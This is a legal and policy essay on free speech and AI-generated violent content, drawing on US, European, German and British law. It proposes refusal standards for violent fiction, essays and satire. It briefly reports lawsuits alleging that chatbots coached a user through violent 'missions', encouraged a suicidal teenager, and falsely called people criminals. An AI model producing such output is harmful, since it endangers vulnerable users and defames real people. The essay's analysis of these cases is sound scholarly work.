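Sunstein asks whose rights a restriction affects and whether it targets a viewpoint. A law providing that "No bot may speak ill of the president" would violate the rights of people who wanted to read the criticism, even though the bot has no rights. Sunstein cites *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), which arose when the government refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist. Mandel had no First Amendment right to enter the country, but the Supreme Court recognized that the American academics who had invited him had rights of their own, though it ruled for the government. Sunstein also explains why a ban on incitement is not viewpoint discrimination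 of the forbidden kind. A state may punish someone who incites a crowd with "Destroy this building!" even though it doesn't punish anyone for saying "Do not destroy this building!"

Violent content is difficult because a reader's right can protect a text with no author, while the exceptions for incitement and threats depend on what an author intended or disregarded. Sunstein's premise that unprotected speech stays unprotected when AI produces it is easy to apply to false advertising, which a court can identify by checking the claims. But if a model writes a call to burn down a house and nobody intended it to, the incitement exception, read literally, would not apply, and the reader's right would protect the text. Sunstein suggests that courts may need to ask whether the people behind the system were reckless or negligent. AEI mentions in passing that who the speaker is and whether that person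 is at fault may be separate questions.

### Rulings from 2026

In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported that courts had not yet given definitive guidance and the litigation over the Florida State University shooting was still at an early stage. Two August 2026 rulings on related subjects may indicate how courts will approach the question.

A federal judge in San Jose refused to block a California law on algorithmic feeds for children. The judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that predictive algorithms that show users "interesting" content are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. In the judge's view, the First Amendment protects blocking speech but not recommending it. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticized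 this distinction. If courts extended the distinction to chatbots, which is far from certain, a developer's refusals might be better protected than its answers.

The other ruling, from the Ninth Circuit, concerned AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The court held that under the federal hacking law a person, not the agent, does the "accessing". Techdirt noted that the challenge is working out which person. The case was not about speech, but a court applying the same approach to an agent's threats would look for a human speaker and face the same difficulty.

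### Substitutes for the speaker's intent

A developer writing a content policy can't wait for courts to settle this. It has three plausible alternatives to asking about the mental state of whoever wrote the words.

Whether a model should produce a given text can depend on the user's purpose. It should help a hospital receptionist transcribe a voicemail in which a former patient promises to shoot a nurse, but refuse to help the former patient put the same words in a letter to the nurse. Purpose is much less useful when the dangerous ideas come from the model. The Free Speech Center describes a suit in which a father alleges that Google's Gemini coached his son through a series of elaborate violent "missions" that ended in the son's suicide. If that is what happened, a rule based on what the son wanted when he opened the app would not have caught the problem.

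*The developer's knowledge or recklessness.* Libel law offers the most experience with this substitute for intent. A public figure suing for libel must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. Dobson Santiago reports that a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the host could not show negligence or actual malice. Volokh argues that the position changes if someone alerts the company to a particular falsehood and it takes no reasonable steps to stop the model repeating it, because the company then knows that its software is spreading something false. Grybniak is suing Google and xAI on similar facts. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes output stating that he had committed securities fraud, which he denies, and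 reports his allegation that such output continued after he told both companies about the errors.

The same reasoning works well for some violent output. If a user's mother tells a companion app's staff that one of its characters keeps urging users to hurt their former partners, and the staff leave the character running, they are responsible for what it writes next. Knowledge is harder to prove when nobody has complained. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a suit in which the activist Robby Starbuck offers a novel theory for proving Google's actual malice, based on a chatbot that allegedly "rats out its maker". A chatbot's account of its maker's motives is poor evidence, because it comes from the same system that allegedly invented the libel.

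A knowledge test can also favour a company that never studies its product's dangers. Conway allowed the plaintiff to proceed with a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies in distributing a defective product. Florida law requires actual knowledge for such a claim, and negligence or recklessness in not knowing is not enough. Conway found knowledge plausible because the complaint alleged that Google's own employees had researched the dangers of its models and that internal reports had revealed the defects. A recklessness test would reduce this advantage only a little, since a reckless person must also be aware of the risk.

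Scale also makes it hard to apply a knowledge requirement to developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer receives 50 million requests a year for threatening messages and its safeguards miss one in 100,000. The developer is practically certain that its system will write about 500 threats next year, but it can't identify any of them in advance. If general knowledge is enough, the developer is guilty of all 500, however good its safeguards are. If the law requires knowledge of a particular threat, the developer is guilty of none, even if its safeguards miss one in ten. It would be more sensible to ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have missed fewer. Volokh expects courts to ask something like this in libel suits by private figures, who often need to prove only negligence.

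*The meaning and probable effect of the text.* This substitute also has a parallel in libel law, where courts consider the "natural and probable effect" of a statement on the "average lay reader". Volokh argues that readers take an AI model's output as factual, partly because AI companies advertise their models as reliable, and that a general warning about errors does not change this. He is answering observers who compare a model to someone pulling Scrabble tiles from a bag and conclude that its output makes no factual claims. For violent content, the equivalent questions are whether an ordinary reader would understand a text as a threat or a call to attack someone, and how likely the text is to cause harm.

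Suppose a tenants' campaign lets an AI agent run its social media account, and the agent posts a landlord's address and tells followers to bring petrol. Nobody at the campaign asked for the post, and the developer had no warning. The post is still a call to arson, and whoever can take it down should do so immediately. Sunstein would let a court order an AI system's creators to stop its unprotected speech if they can, and treats whether they should pay damages as a separate question.

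Sewell Setzer's last conversation shows how badly this approach can fail. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) recounts that he asked the Daenerys chatbot what it would say if he could "come home right now", and it replied "Please do my sweet king". An average reader who saw only those lines would find them affectionate. The danger came from the rest of his history with the app, where, according to his mother's complaint, characters had made remarks about suicide. The same could happen with an attack on other people. A user might write that tomorrow he will "put things right" at the rent office, and a companion might reply that it is proud of him. A developer can reduce this problem by having the model consider the whole conversation, but then the meaning of the reply depends largely on what the user is planning, so the developer is back to judging purpose.

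### Refusing without blaming anyone

Criminal law requires a guilty mind mainly because a conviction is a serious penalty that people should not suffer for an innocent mistake. A refusal carries no such penalty, so a content policy can base refusals on what a text means and what it is likely to do, along with the user's purpose where the conversation reveals it. Nobody has to decide whether the user is wicked or the developer was reckless. By the same standard, the model should leave out the threat in the last line of the email about the deposit, even though no one involved would have meant it.

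A policy that doesn't require a guilty mind gives less protection to people who express themselves badly. Gregory Hess, who said that protesters would take the street "later" or "again", won his case partly because witnesses did not think he was urging anyone on. A protester who asks a model to put the same sentence on a leaflet has no such witnesses. People who are angry, or writing in a second language, are especially likely to ask for something that sounds worse than they intend. The Free Speech Center predicts that developers will restrict what their models can say if they face broad liability for harm that follows a chatbot's advice. A developer can compensate for the missing requirement by setting a higher threshold for the text itself, so that the model refuses to write a clear instruction to attack someone but not a sentence that merely could be read that way.

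The argument for ignoring guilt also stops applying once a company uses refusals as evidence against a user. If ten refusals in a month lead automatically to a ban, the company penalizes the user without asking what they were trying to do. A hospital receptionist with ten threatening voicemails to transcribe could be banned this way if the model wrongly refused each one. Before closing an account, a reviewer should find out why the user wanted the text.

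## Telling fiction and argument from advocacy of violence

A model that refuses requests because of what a text means will have trouble with fiction. Characters in novels threaten landlords, plan bombings and call for massacres, and the novelists don't intend any of it. American courts have dealt with violent art mainly when a state restricted it or when victims' families blamed a game, film or record for a killing. The makers have won nearly every time, but some of the courts' reasons depend on facts that aren't true of a chatbot.

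### Games, films and records

The leading case on state restrictions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The Court struck the law down. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, said it is "difficult to distinguish politics from entertainment, and dangerous to try", and refused to add violence to the short list of unprotected categories of speech. He noted that children's stories already contain violence, as when Hansel and Gretel bake their captor in an oven.

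California relied on psychological studies, which Scalia thought showed at best a correlation between playing violent games and tiny effects. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as *explode* than as *explore*. The state's main researcher had admitted finding the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons.

The state also argued that games are different because players take part in the violence. Scalia answered that children had been choosing their own endings in adventure books since 1969. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed only that the law was too vague, and thought Scalia had dismissed the new technology too quickly. Alito wrote that a book can offer a handful of paths, while a player makes many choices and can use photographs to create characters who closely resemble actual people. His description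 fits chatbots even better than the games of 2011, because a user can cast a real neighbour as the victim and direct the story line by line. Alito's argument is a reason not to assume that studies of older media settle the matter, though it isn't evidence that such stories cause violence.

Suits by victims' families raise the question of cause more directly. In December 1997 Michael Carneal, fourteen, shot and killed three students and wounded five others at his high school in Paducah, Kentucky. He had played *Doom* and *Quake*, and he owned a tape of *The Basketball Diaries*, a film whose hero dreams of killing classmates. The dead students' parents sued the makers of the games and the film, and lost. Judge Danny Boggs of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held in *James v. Meow Media, Inc.* (2002) that the companies could not have foreseen the killings. He thought it "simply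 too far a leap" from shooting characters on a screen, which millions of people did, to shooting people in a classroom.

Boggs conceded that this looked like a bare assertion, since it is "not utter craziness" to predict that someone like Carneal exists. He therefore added policy reasons. People may usually assume that others will not commit crimes. In the exceptions he found, the defendant knew that a particular person was dangerous and supplied the means anyway, whereas these companies "had no idea Carneal even existed".

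The court decided the case under Kentucky law and left the constitutional question open, but Boggs explained why the parents would probably have failed under *Brandenburg* too. The companies did not intend any violence, and the parents claimed that the games had gradually worn down Carneal's conscience, which Boggs called a "glacial process of personality development". The parents argued that *Brandenburg* was written for political advocacy and that entertainment should face a looser test, but Boggs noted that federal courts had generally applied *Brandenburg* to all expression. The Supreme Court declined to hear the parents' appeal, as Education Week (2003) reported.

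In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), the family of a Texas state trooper sued the rapper Tupac Shakur and his record companies over the trooper's shooting. Ronald Howard shot the trooper, Bill Davidson, in April 1992 after Davidson pulled him over in a stolen car. Howard had been listening to Shakur's album *2Pacalypse Now*, which includes songs whose narrators shoot police officers. He blamed the music at his sentencing, but the jury sentenced him to death. In the family's suit, the judge found the risk of harm too low for negligence, according to Kunich's 2000 article in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*. The album had sold more than 400,000 copies, and nobody had linked any other violence to it.

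The rate of one alleged killing per 400,000 copies is very rough, because Howard had an obvious motive to blame the album and other cases may have gone unnoticed. It is also a poor guide to what happens when a model writes calls to violence on request. Most people who bought the album presumably liked the music, but someone who asks for a speech urging the murder of a real official has already shown an interest in the subject.

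The judge added, without needing to, that the album was not incitement. Kunich disagrees, arguing that "imminent" in *Brandenburg* refers to how likely the harm is rather than how quickly it follows. Kunich would allow some suits over shockingly violent entertainment that seems designed for people with an appetite for killing, which would exclude *Hamlet*. Firester and Jones (2000), in *Catchin' the Heat of the Beat*, consider much gangsta rap political speech and fear instead that judges read *Brandenburg* so differently that one of them could arbitrarily hold a song to be incitement.

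In other suits, judges looked for an instruction in the work or an intention behind it. Someone who had just watched *The Warriors*, a film about street gangs, stabbed a Massachusetts boy to death. The state's highest court ruled for the studio because the film did not "order or command anyone to any concrete action at any specific time". In a suit over *Natural Born Killers*, a Louisiana judge found no proof after two years of evidence-gathering that the director, Oliver Stone, or the distributor had meant to incite violence, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Judge dismisses 'Natural Born Killers' incitement case* (2001).

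The California Supreme Court did hold a radio station liable in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), for a contest in which listeners raced by car to find a disc jockey. Kunich points out that the broadcasts never directly told anyone to speed. They were entertainment, but they sent listeners to real places while there was still time to get there first.

The makers of *Doom* sold one fixed game to millions of strangers. Suppose instead that a fourteen-year-old spends a month with a chatbot writing a story about a shooting at his own school, using his classmates' names and asking each night for more detail. Even if no employee has read the story, the company's system has a great deal of information about him, so Boggs's main reason for finding the killings unforeseeable would be much weaker.

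### A poet and a cartoonist in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a state had good enough reasons for a particular punishment, so it weighs the form and probable effect of a work more openly than American courts do.

Hüseyin Karataş, a psychologist of Kurdish origin, published a book of poems in 1991 about a rebellion in Dersim, in eastern Turkey. One poem contains the line "I invite you to die", and another asks whether blood must not be "washed in blood". A Turkish security court convicted him of separatist propaganda, and after a review he faced more than thirteen months in prison and a fine. In *Case of Karataş v. Turkey* (1999), the majority of the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a literal reader might see incitement to violence in the poems. It still ruled for Karataş, because poetry reaches few readers and it read the poems as "an expression of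 deep distress" more than a call to an uprising. It also gave great weight to the severity of the sentence.

Dissenting judges at the European Court of Human Rights thought the same lines urged readers to armed violence, and they disputed the claim that poetry has little impact. They had a point about its impact, since people can sing a poem at a rally or paint a line of it on a wall.

Denis Leroy, a French cartoonist, lost his case at the European Court of Human Rights over a cartoon about the attacks of September 11, 2001. Within hours of the attacks, he drew the towers collapsing, with the caption "We have all dreamt of it... Hamas did it". The caption parodied a Sony advertising slogan, according to *European Court of Human Rights*, Voorhoof's (2009) summary of the case. A Basque weekly published the cartoon two days after the attacks. The French courts fined Leroy 1,500 euros for complicity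 in condoning terrorism, according to ECHR Blog's *Judgment on Apology of Terrorism* (2008).

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Leroy c. France* (2008), Leroy said his cartoon was meant to depict the destruction of the American empire. The judges read the caption as approval of mass murder and unanimously found that the fine had not violated his freedom of expression. They also considered how soon the cartoon had appeared after the September 11 attacks and the tensions in the Basque Country. Law and Pluralism's *Leroy v. France* notes that the ruling attaches importance to the language used and its general context.

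Karataş won his case over poems that invited readers to die, while Leroy lost his over a cartoon that asked nobody to do anything. Leroy's "we" spoke for himself and his readers with no character in between, and the victims had been dead for only two days, which may help explain the difference. Audience size does not, since the Basque weekly that ran the cartoon also had few readers. Leroy's punishment, a fine of 1,500 euros, was also far lighter than Karataş's. Karataş might well have lost if Turkey had only fined him that amount, so his victory is weak evidence that a model should write such poems for anyone who asks.

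### The cues and what happens to them

Courts use roughly five cues to tell violent art from advocacy: the genre of the work, its audience, who is speaking within it, whether it points to a real target, and whether it reads as a call to act.

Someone who reaches a militia leader's speech on page 212 of a published novel can tell it is fiction from the cover, the author's name and the 211 pages of story before it. When a model writes the same speech, the only sign that it is fiction may be the user's request, which stays behind in the chat when the user posts the speech as a real manifesto. Passages from books can also be judged out of context. A dissenter at the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the court, objected that Turkey had convicted Karataş on six brief excerpts. In a 2007 defamation case over a novel, the *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges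 Rozakis, Bratza, Tulkens and Šikuta* criticized the ruling for ultimately resting on three lines. Those judges could still consult the whole book, but a stranger who finds a generated speech online has no larger work to consult.

Courts have counted both small and large audiences in favor of those responsible for a work. Karataş's poems were protected partly because few people read poetry. Shakur's record companies were helped by the size of his audience, since hundreds of thousands of people had bought the album and only one had allegedly killed anyone. Both arguments depend on a work that has already reached its public, which a newly generated poem has not. A model can use audience mainly when the user names it, as in "for our meeting tonight".

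The *speaker within the work* gives an author some distance from the words. At his trial, Karataş pointed out that one passage, in which a man of seventy-five dies promising that "the young Kurd shall take vengeance", was in quotation marks and did not express his opinion. The Turkish court convicted him anyway, and the judges in Strasbourg did not discuss the point. In role-play this distance can disappear even if nobody copies the text, because a chatbot playing a militia leader may tell a user who owns a rifle to fetch it, whereas the leader in a novel would be speaking to an imaginary recruit.

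When someone copies a text, any reference to a *real target* is copied with it. Anthony Elonis presented his posts as song lyrics, but they were about his wife. In *Karataş*, the European Court of Human Rights gave states more latitude where remarks incite violence against an individual, a public official or part of the population. A real target is probably the most useful cue for a developer. It works better for politicians than for private people, because a model may be able to identify a governor but can't determine whether the "Mr Pell" in a story is the user's neighbour.

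The *call to act* depends on who is being told to do what. Characters in novels give one another orders, and readers don't take those orders as meant for them. Without the story, the sentence "Take your rifles to the town hall" is addressed to whoever reads it.

None of these cues helps with instructions. A correct bomb recipe works equally well when the militia leader explains it in a story set in an invented country or in the year 2190. *Hit Man*, the murder manual from the *Rice* case, was first written as a crime novel. A developer can allow a scene in which a character builds the bomb but have the model leave out the quantities, which few thriller readers would miss.

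### One speech, five versions

Suppose a user is writing a novel and asks for a chapter in which a militia leader, Captain Voss, addresses his followers in the invented town of Kettle Ford:

"They sold the mill and they sold the river, and the mayor signed both papers. Take your rifles to the town hall and make him pay in blood."

A frightened clerk watches from the back of the crowd and describes the scene. The user then asks for changes, one at a time. The town becomes Dayton, Ohio. Voss names the city's real mayor. He tells the crowd to come at noon next Friday. Finally, the user asks for the speech alone, without Voss, the clerk or the rest of the chapter.

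| Version | Genre | Audience | Speaker | Real target | Call to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented town | Novel | Readers of the novel | Voss | None | Only characters could obey it |
| Real town | Novel | Readers of the novel | Voss | A town hall, and whoever is mayor | A reader could obey it |
| Named official | Novel | Readers of the novel | Voss | A named person | The same |
| Date added | Novel | Readers of the novel | Voss | The same | A reader would know when to come |
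| Story removed | Manifesto | Anyone who sees it | Whoever posts it | The same | Addressed directly to the reader |

The speech identifies its target even before it names the official, because Dayton has only one mayor at a time and anyone can look up who it is. Adding the name makes the speech more frightening to the mayor without making the mayor much easier to find. The date matters because it turns a general call for violence into a call for violence at a set time, which comes closer to imminence in the legal sense.

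Genre, audience and speaker all change together at the last step, between the fourth version and the fifth. This is awkward for a developer because the user can take that step without the model, by deleting the clerk in about five seconds. A model that relied on genre, audience and speaker would write the fourth version for the novel and refuse the fifth, although anyone who had the fourth could easily make the fifth.

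It makes more sense to ask what would be left of each version if somebody removed the story. The first would leave a speech sending people to a town that doesn't exist, so the model can write it, and can even supply the speech on its own for an actor to practise. The second would leave a call to take guns to a real building, though it wouldn't say when. Refusing such requests outright would rule out many ordinary thrillers. The model can instead tie the speech to the plot by giving the fictional Dayton an invented mayor, having Voss refer to events in earlier chapters, and letting the clerk interrupt. These changes take almost nothing away from the novelist, and a user who wanted a manifesto would have to rewrite the speech.

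If a request uses the real mayor's name, the model should normally offer an invented one, though some serious fiction warrants an exception. In Nicholson Baker's novel *Checkpoint* (2004), two men argue over whether one of them should assassinate George W. Bush, then president. A flat ban on real officials would have stopped a model from helping with it. But because Baker's characters argue with each other, a reader who copied out a page would have part of a dialogue rather than a speech to post. If Voss's speech names a real mayor and a date next week, the model should refuse to write it in that form, whatever the user says about their novel. It can keep the date if the mayor and the town are invented.

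### Essays, old documents and satire

In an essay defending political violence, the author argues directly rather than through a character. The First Amendment protects the essay as advocacy. Suppose it argues that citizens may kill a tyrant who has closed off every peaceful remedy. It is still political philosophy if it is set in a real country instead of an imaginary one. Naming the country's ruler as such a tyrant changes more than it did in the novel, because readers can now conclude that they may kill the ruler, even if the author never tells them to. Adding the date of a public appearance turns that conclusion into something like a plan. If the user then removes the reasoning, the text contains only the ruler's name, the date and the claim that the ruler may be killed.

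American law would probably protect the version with the ruler's name, since it still doesn't direct anyone to act soon. A developer can reasonably be stricter. The model can write the general argument, and it can write a scathing essay on the ruler's record, but it should be reluctant to combine them into a case for killing a living person. This will frustrate some exiles with excellent reasons to hate a real dictator. But they can make the connection themselves in a sentence, and a model can't reliably distinguish them from someone who wrongly believes a local councillor is a tyrant.

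A real historical document, such as a pamphlet from 1932, may name a town, an official and a day, and call on its readers to attack, with no story around it. Everything in the text points to advocacy of violence, but it is usually harmless because the official is dead and the day has passed. A model can reproduce, translate or imitate it for a history student. The danger comes from updating it, as when a user asks for the same pamphlet with this year's date and a serving minister's name.

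Some old calls to violence are still dangerous, however. A pamphlet calling for attacks on Jews can be used today almost unchanged. The Turkish authorities made a similar argument in *Karataş*, that praise of an old rebellion could inflame a conflict then in about its fifteenth year. But they used that concern to punish a poet for the word "Kurdistan", which is a good reason to judge a document by what it tells people to do and to whom, rather than by how much its subject still upsets a government.

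Satire has to name real targets to work, and it often praises what it means to attack. A mock campaign speech in which a candidate promises to shoot the homeless can be a fair joke about the candidate. The speech is broad comedy if the town is invented, and becomes political satire if the town and candidate are real. The militia speech became worrying at that same point. Adding a date and a meeting place for supporters would endanger homeless people in that town, because some readers might miss the joke. If someone removed the comic frame, the speech would look like a sincere promise by the real candidate, so a model should build the absurdity into the speech itself, where it is harder to cut out.

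Leroy's cartoon depicted an attack on a real target but didn't call for action, and its date mattered because the attack had just happened, not because another was coming. *Brandenburg* would almost certainly protect it. A developer may have good reasons to stop its model from writing such a caption two days after a massacre, including the feelings of the bereaved, but preventing incitement is not a convincing one. If a teacher asks about the case twenty-five years later, the model can quote the caption and explain when Leroy wrote it.

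## European standards: context, glorification and danger

European states, unlike American ones, can punish people for glorifying or justifying violence, as France did with the cartoonist Denis Leroy. EU law requires them to do so in some circumstances. Whether a punishment is lawful depends heavily on who spoke, to whom, and what else was happening at the time.

### How the Strasbourg court reviews a conviction

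Someone punished by a national court for violent speech can ask the European Court of Human Rights whether the punishment violated Article 10. The judges first ask whether the punishment was "prescribed by law", so that the speaker could have foreseen it, with a lawyer's help if necessary. They then ask whether the state had a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime or protecting other people's rights. Most cases are decided on the last question, whether the punishment was "necessary in a democratic society". To answer it, the judges look for a pressing social need, adequate reasons from the national courts, and a penalty proportionate to what the speaker did.

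In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the court gathered the factors it had used for this last step in earlier cases. CYRILLA, a database of law on digital rights, reproduces a later judgment that restates them. The judges consider whether the speaker made the statement against a tense political or social background. If so, they have generally accepted some restriction. They also ask whether the words, read in context, are a direct or indirect call to violence, or a justification of violence, hatred or intolerance. Belogubets, a lawyer at the court's registry, lists a further factor, how the statement was made and its capacity to lead to harm, and fairly calls the set a "patchwork". According to *Perinçek*, the result depends on how the factors combine, so a state can win without proving all of them.

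The Convention gives some speech no protection. Article 17 denies Convention rights to people who use them to destroy the rights of others, and the Council of Europe has stated that glorifying violence can be incompatible with the Convention's values. But the court uses Article 17 sparingly. It declined to apply the article even to Leroy, and weighed his cartoon under Article 10 instead.

### Four speakers

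In an August 1987 interview from a military prison, Mehdi Zana, a former mayor of Diyarbakır in south-eastern Turkey, said he supported the "national liberation movement" of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. He added that he was against massacres and that the PKK killed women and children by mistake. A major national newspaper printed the remarks while the PKK was killing civilians in the region, and a Turkish court sentenced him to twelve months in prison. In *Zana v. Turkey* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 10, by twelve votes to eight. The majority thought the remarks were ambiguous and, coming from a former mayor, could worsen an already explosive situation. An American prosecutor would have had no case, because Zana had not told anyone to do anything.

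Kamil Tekin Sürek was the main shareholder in a company that published a weekly review. In August 1992 the review printed two readers' letters accusing the Turkish army of massacring Kurds, and a court fined him. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the fine by eleven votes to six in *Sürek v. Turkey (No. 1)* (1999), on the same day it ruled for the poet Hüseyin Karataş. The court read the letters as "an appeal to bloody revenge" and noted that one of them exposed people to possible attack by naming them. The letters were plain prose, unlike Karataş's poems, and Sürek's only penalty was a modest fine.

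Sürek had not written or endorsed the letters. The judges still held him responsible, because an owner who can shape a publication's editorial direction shares the duties of its staff. American courts would ask what Sürek himself intended. His liability under the European ruling should interest AI companies, which also provide an outlet for words their employees did not write. But the precedent is not close, because someone at the review read the letters and chose to print them.

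Doğu Perinçek, the leader of a small Turkish party, said at three public meetings in Switzerland in 2005 that the Armenian genocide was an "international lie". Swiss courts convicted him of racial discrimination and fined him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for him by ten votes to seven. Switzerland had argued that the conviction served to prevent disorder and to protect the dignity of Armenians. The judges accepted only the second aim, since nothing suggested the meetings risked disorder. They found no call for hatred or intolerance in the speeches and no great tension in Switzerland over the subject, and they thought a criminal conviction was too severe.

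In December 2008, the Basque politician Tasio Erkizia Almandoz spoke at a ceremony for an ETA leader known as Argala, who had died in a car bombing thirty years earlier. ETA, an armed group, was still active. Erkizia urged his listeners to reflect on which path would do the state most harm and lead the Basques to a new democratic situation, and ended with a cheer for Argala. Spanish courts sentenced him to a year in prison for glorifying terrorism and barred him from public office for seven years. In *Erkizia Almandoz v. Spain* (2021), the Strasbourg court accepted that the background was tense but found that the speech as a whole contained no direct or indirect call to violence, and ruled that Spain had violated Article 10.

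Zana's and Erkizia's statements are hard to tell apart by their words alone. Both men expressed support for an armed group while it was still killing people, and both left some doubt about whether they supported the killing. Zana spoke to a national newspaper during a wave of attacks, while Erkizia spoke to a gathering of sympathizers. The court's attitudes may also have changed in the 24 years between the rulings. A developer cannot draw a rule from these cases that predicts both results from the text alone.

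### What happens to imminence

None of these four judgments required the state to show that violence would follow within hours or days, but timing mattered in other ways. The PKK's attacks in the weeks around Zana's interview counted against him as part of the background. In *Perinçek*, the judges considered that about ninety years had passed since the massacres of Armenians, and they thought that a state's need to regulate statements about such events diminishes over time.

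A few Strasbourg judges have favoured a test closer to the American one. Judge Giovanni Bonello, dissenting in *Sürek*, drew on American decisions including *Brandenburg* and argued that a state should punish encouragement of violence only when that encouragement creates a "clear and present danger", but the majority did not adopt this test.

A state can also lose a case over words that include a time and a place. In *Savva Terentyev v. Russia* (2018), a blogger had received a suspended prison sentence in Russia for a comment saying that police officers should be burnt in an oven on the main square of every Russian city, twice a day, at noon and midnight. A filter that counted places and times would have rated the comment as extremely specific, but the Strasbourg judges read the line about the ovens as a crude metaphor for cleaning up the police. They found no tense background that might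 have made it dangerous, and ruled for the blogger.

The background factor has one advantage over imminence for a developer. A model usually can't tell when a user will publish a speech, but a model with web access can check whether people are rioting in the town the speech mentions. If they are, that is a good reason to refuse a text that would otherwise be borderline. The danger is that a company will refuse political speech in general whenever politics becomes tense, which is when people most need to speak. The wartime convictions in *Schenck* punished speech at such a time. A developer can limit the damage by considering the background only when the text already urges or justifies violence.

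### What EU law makes states punish

The Strasbourg court sets limits on punishment. The EU also sets minimums, and Directive 2017/541 on combating terrorism contains the most important one for violent speech. Article 5 requires most member states to criminalize *public provocation to commit a terrorist offence*. The offence has four main elements:

- The speaker distributes a message to the public, online or offline.
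- The speaker intends to incite a terrorist offence.
- The message advocates such an offence directly or indirectly, "such as by the glorification of terrorist acts".
- The message causes a danger that someone may commit one.

Suppose a bomb destroys a tax office and a supporter of the bombers posts their portraits with the word "heroes". This is indirect advocacy at most. Whether it is a crime depends on the supporter's intent and on the danger the post creates. Under the directive's preamble, courts should judge that danger by the author, the audience and the context, and consider how significant and credible it is. A post to fifty people who have been discussing the next tax office could meet this test, while the same post on a history forum probably would not. Nobody has to carry out an attack, and the danger doesn't have to be imminent. The danger requirement resembles *Brandenburg*'s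 likelihood requirement, but it is much easier to meet, because a "danger" that something "may" happen is far less than a high probability that it will.

The directive applies only to terrorist offences, which require an aim such as seriously intimidating a population or compelling a government to act. It would not cover a post praising a tenant who shot a landlord over the rent.

Framework Decision 2008/913 requires member states to punish people who publicly incite violence or hatred against a group, or a member of a group, defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020) reduced this to whether a statement addresses a protected group and whether it incites hatred or violence against that group. They drew on German case law to define *inciting*, which requires a clear intent to influence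 other people and goes beyond endorsement.

The list of protected groups leads to odd results. Zufall and colleagues studied a post that called for people on the left to be shot. It incites violence, but the framework does not require states to punish it because political opinion is not on the list. A post complaining that too few synagogues were on fire did fall under the framework, even though it was phrased as a remark. Zufall and colleagues also considered "foreigners" and "refugees" too general to count as protected groups. A developer that used this law to define violent content would end up with a model that protected Catholics better than refugees or socialists. States may punish more than the framework requires, but they may also choose to punish only conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or likely to disturb public order.

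### Five German offences

Germany goes much further. Its Criminal Code divides violent speech among several sections, and the differences between them are easiest to see when each is applied to the same hypothetical event, the firebombing of a letting agency in Leipzig.

| Section | Offence | A post that might qualify | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Calling on others to commit a crime | "Burn the Dresden branch too" | Public, at a meeting, or by disseminating content |
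| 126 | Threatening a listed serious crime | "We'll burn the Dresden branch next" | Capable of disturbing the public peace |
| 130 | Inciting hatred or violence against part of the population | "Burn the refugees out of their flats" | Capable of disturbing the public peace |
| 130a | Giving instructions for a listed serious crime | A firebomb guide with a slogan urging readers to use it | The text, or the person spreading it, is meant to encourage the crime |
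| 140 | Approving of a listed serious crime | "Whoever did this deserves a medal" | Public, and capable of disturbing the public peace |

Under section 111, someone whose public call to commit a crime succeeds faces the same penalty as a person who privately talks a friend into it. If nobody responds, the maximum is five years in prison. The offence resembles American incitement, but without the requirements that the crime be imminent and likely, so a call to burn down the Dresden branch next spring would be enough.

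Section 140 has no American equivalent. Until 2021 it covered only approval of crimes already committed or attempted. The legislature then removed that condition, so people can now commit the offence by publicly approving of a murder that has not happened. The words must be capable of disturbing the public peace, but a prosecutor doesn't have to show that they did. Several of these sections require only this capacity, which is easier to prove than danger in a particular case. It is also easier to estimate from a text alone, as a model has to.

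Section 130a is probably the most useful of the five for a developer, because it separates information from encouragement. It covers instructions only if the text is designed to make readers willing to commit the crime, or if the person who spreads it has that purpose. That description would easily have fit *Hit Man* but not a chemistry textbook. The section also exempts art, research, teaching and reporting. A developer should apply this distinction only to borderline information, and refuse a bomb recipe even if the text doesn't encourage anyone to use it.

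### Encouraging terrorism in Britain

Section 1 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to publish a statement that a reasonable person would likely understand as encouraging members of the public to commit, prepare or instigate acts of terrorism. The publisher must intend that effect or be reckless about it, which is a lower standard than the EU directive's. It doesn't matter whether the statement encouraged anybody. The maximum sentence is fifteen years.

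Indirect encouragement is enough under the Act, and praise counts if it glorifies terrorism and readers could infer that they should imitate the conduct "in existing circumstances". Praising the German officers who tried to blow up Hitler in 1944 glorifies a bombing, but readers would not conclude that they should plant a bomb now. They could draw that conclusion if someone praised last month's attack on a minister and added that there are plenty of other ministers.

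A developer could use this condition almost unchanged. Under it, a model could write admiringly about the plotters of 1944 but refuse a tribute to a recent killer that ends with the question of who will be next. It also handles Erkizia's cheer better than a ban on praising members of armed groups would. It is still hard to judge what readers would infer, especially in a conflict that has lasted for decades, where a eulogy for a man who died thirty years ago may be as much about the present as the past.

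### One reader is not the public

Suppose a user in Leipzig asks a chatbot to praise the firebombing and reads the answer without sharing it. Section 140 does not apply, because nobody has approved of anything in public. Section 111 and the terrorism directive also require an audience, section 1 of the British Act refers to publication to members of the public, and the Framework Decision covers public incitement. Legislators wanted to prevent speakers from stirring up a population, and they had no reason to think about a text produced at the request of its only reader.

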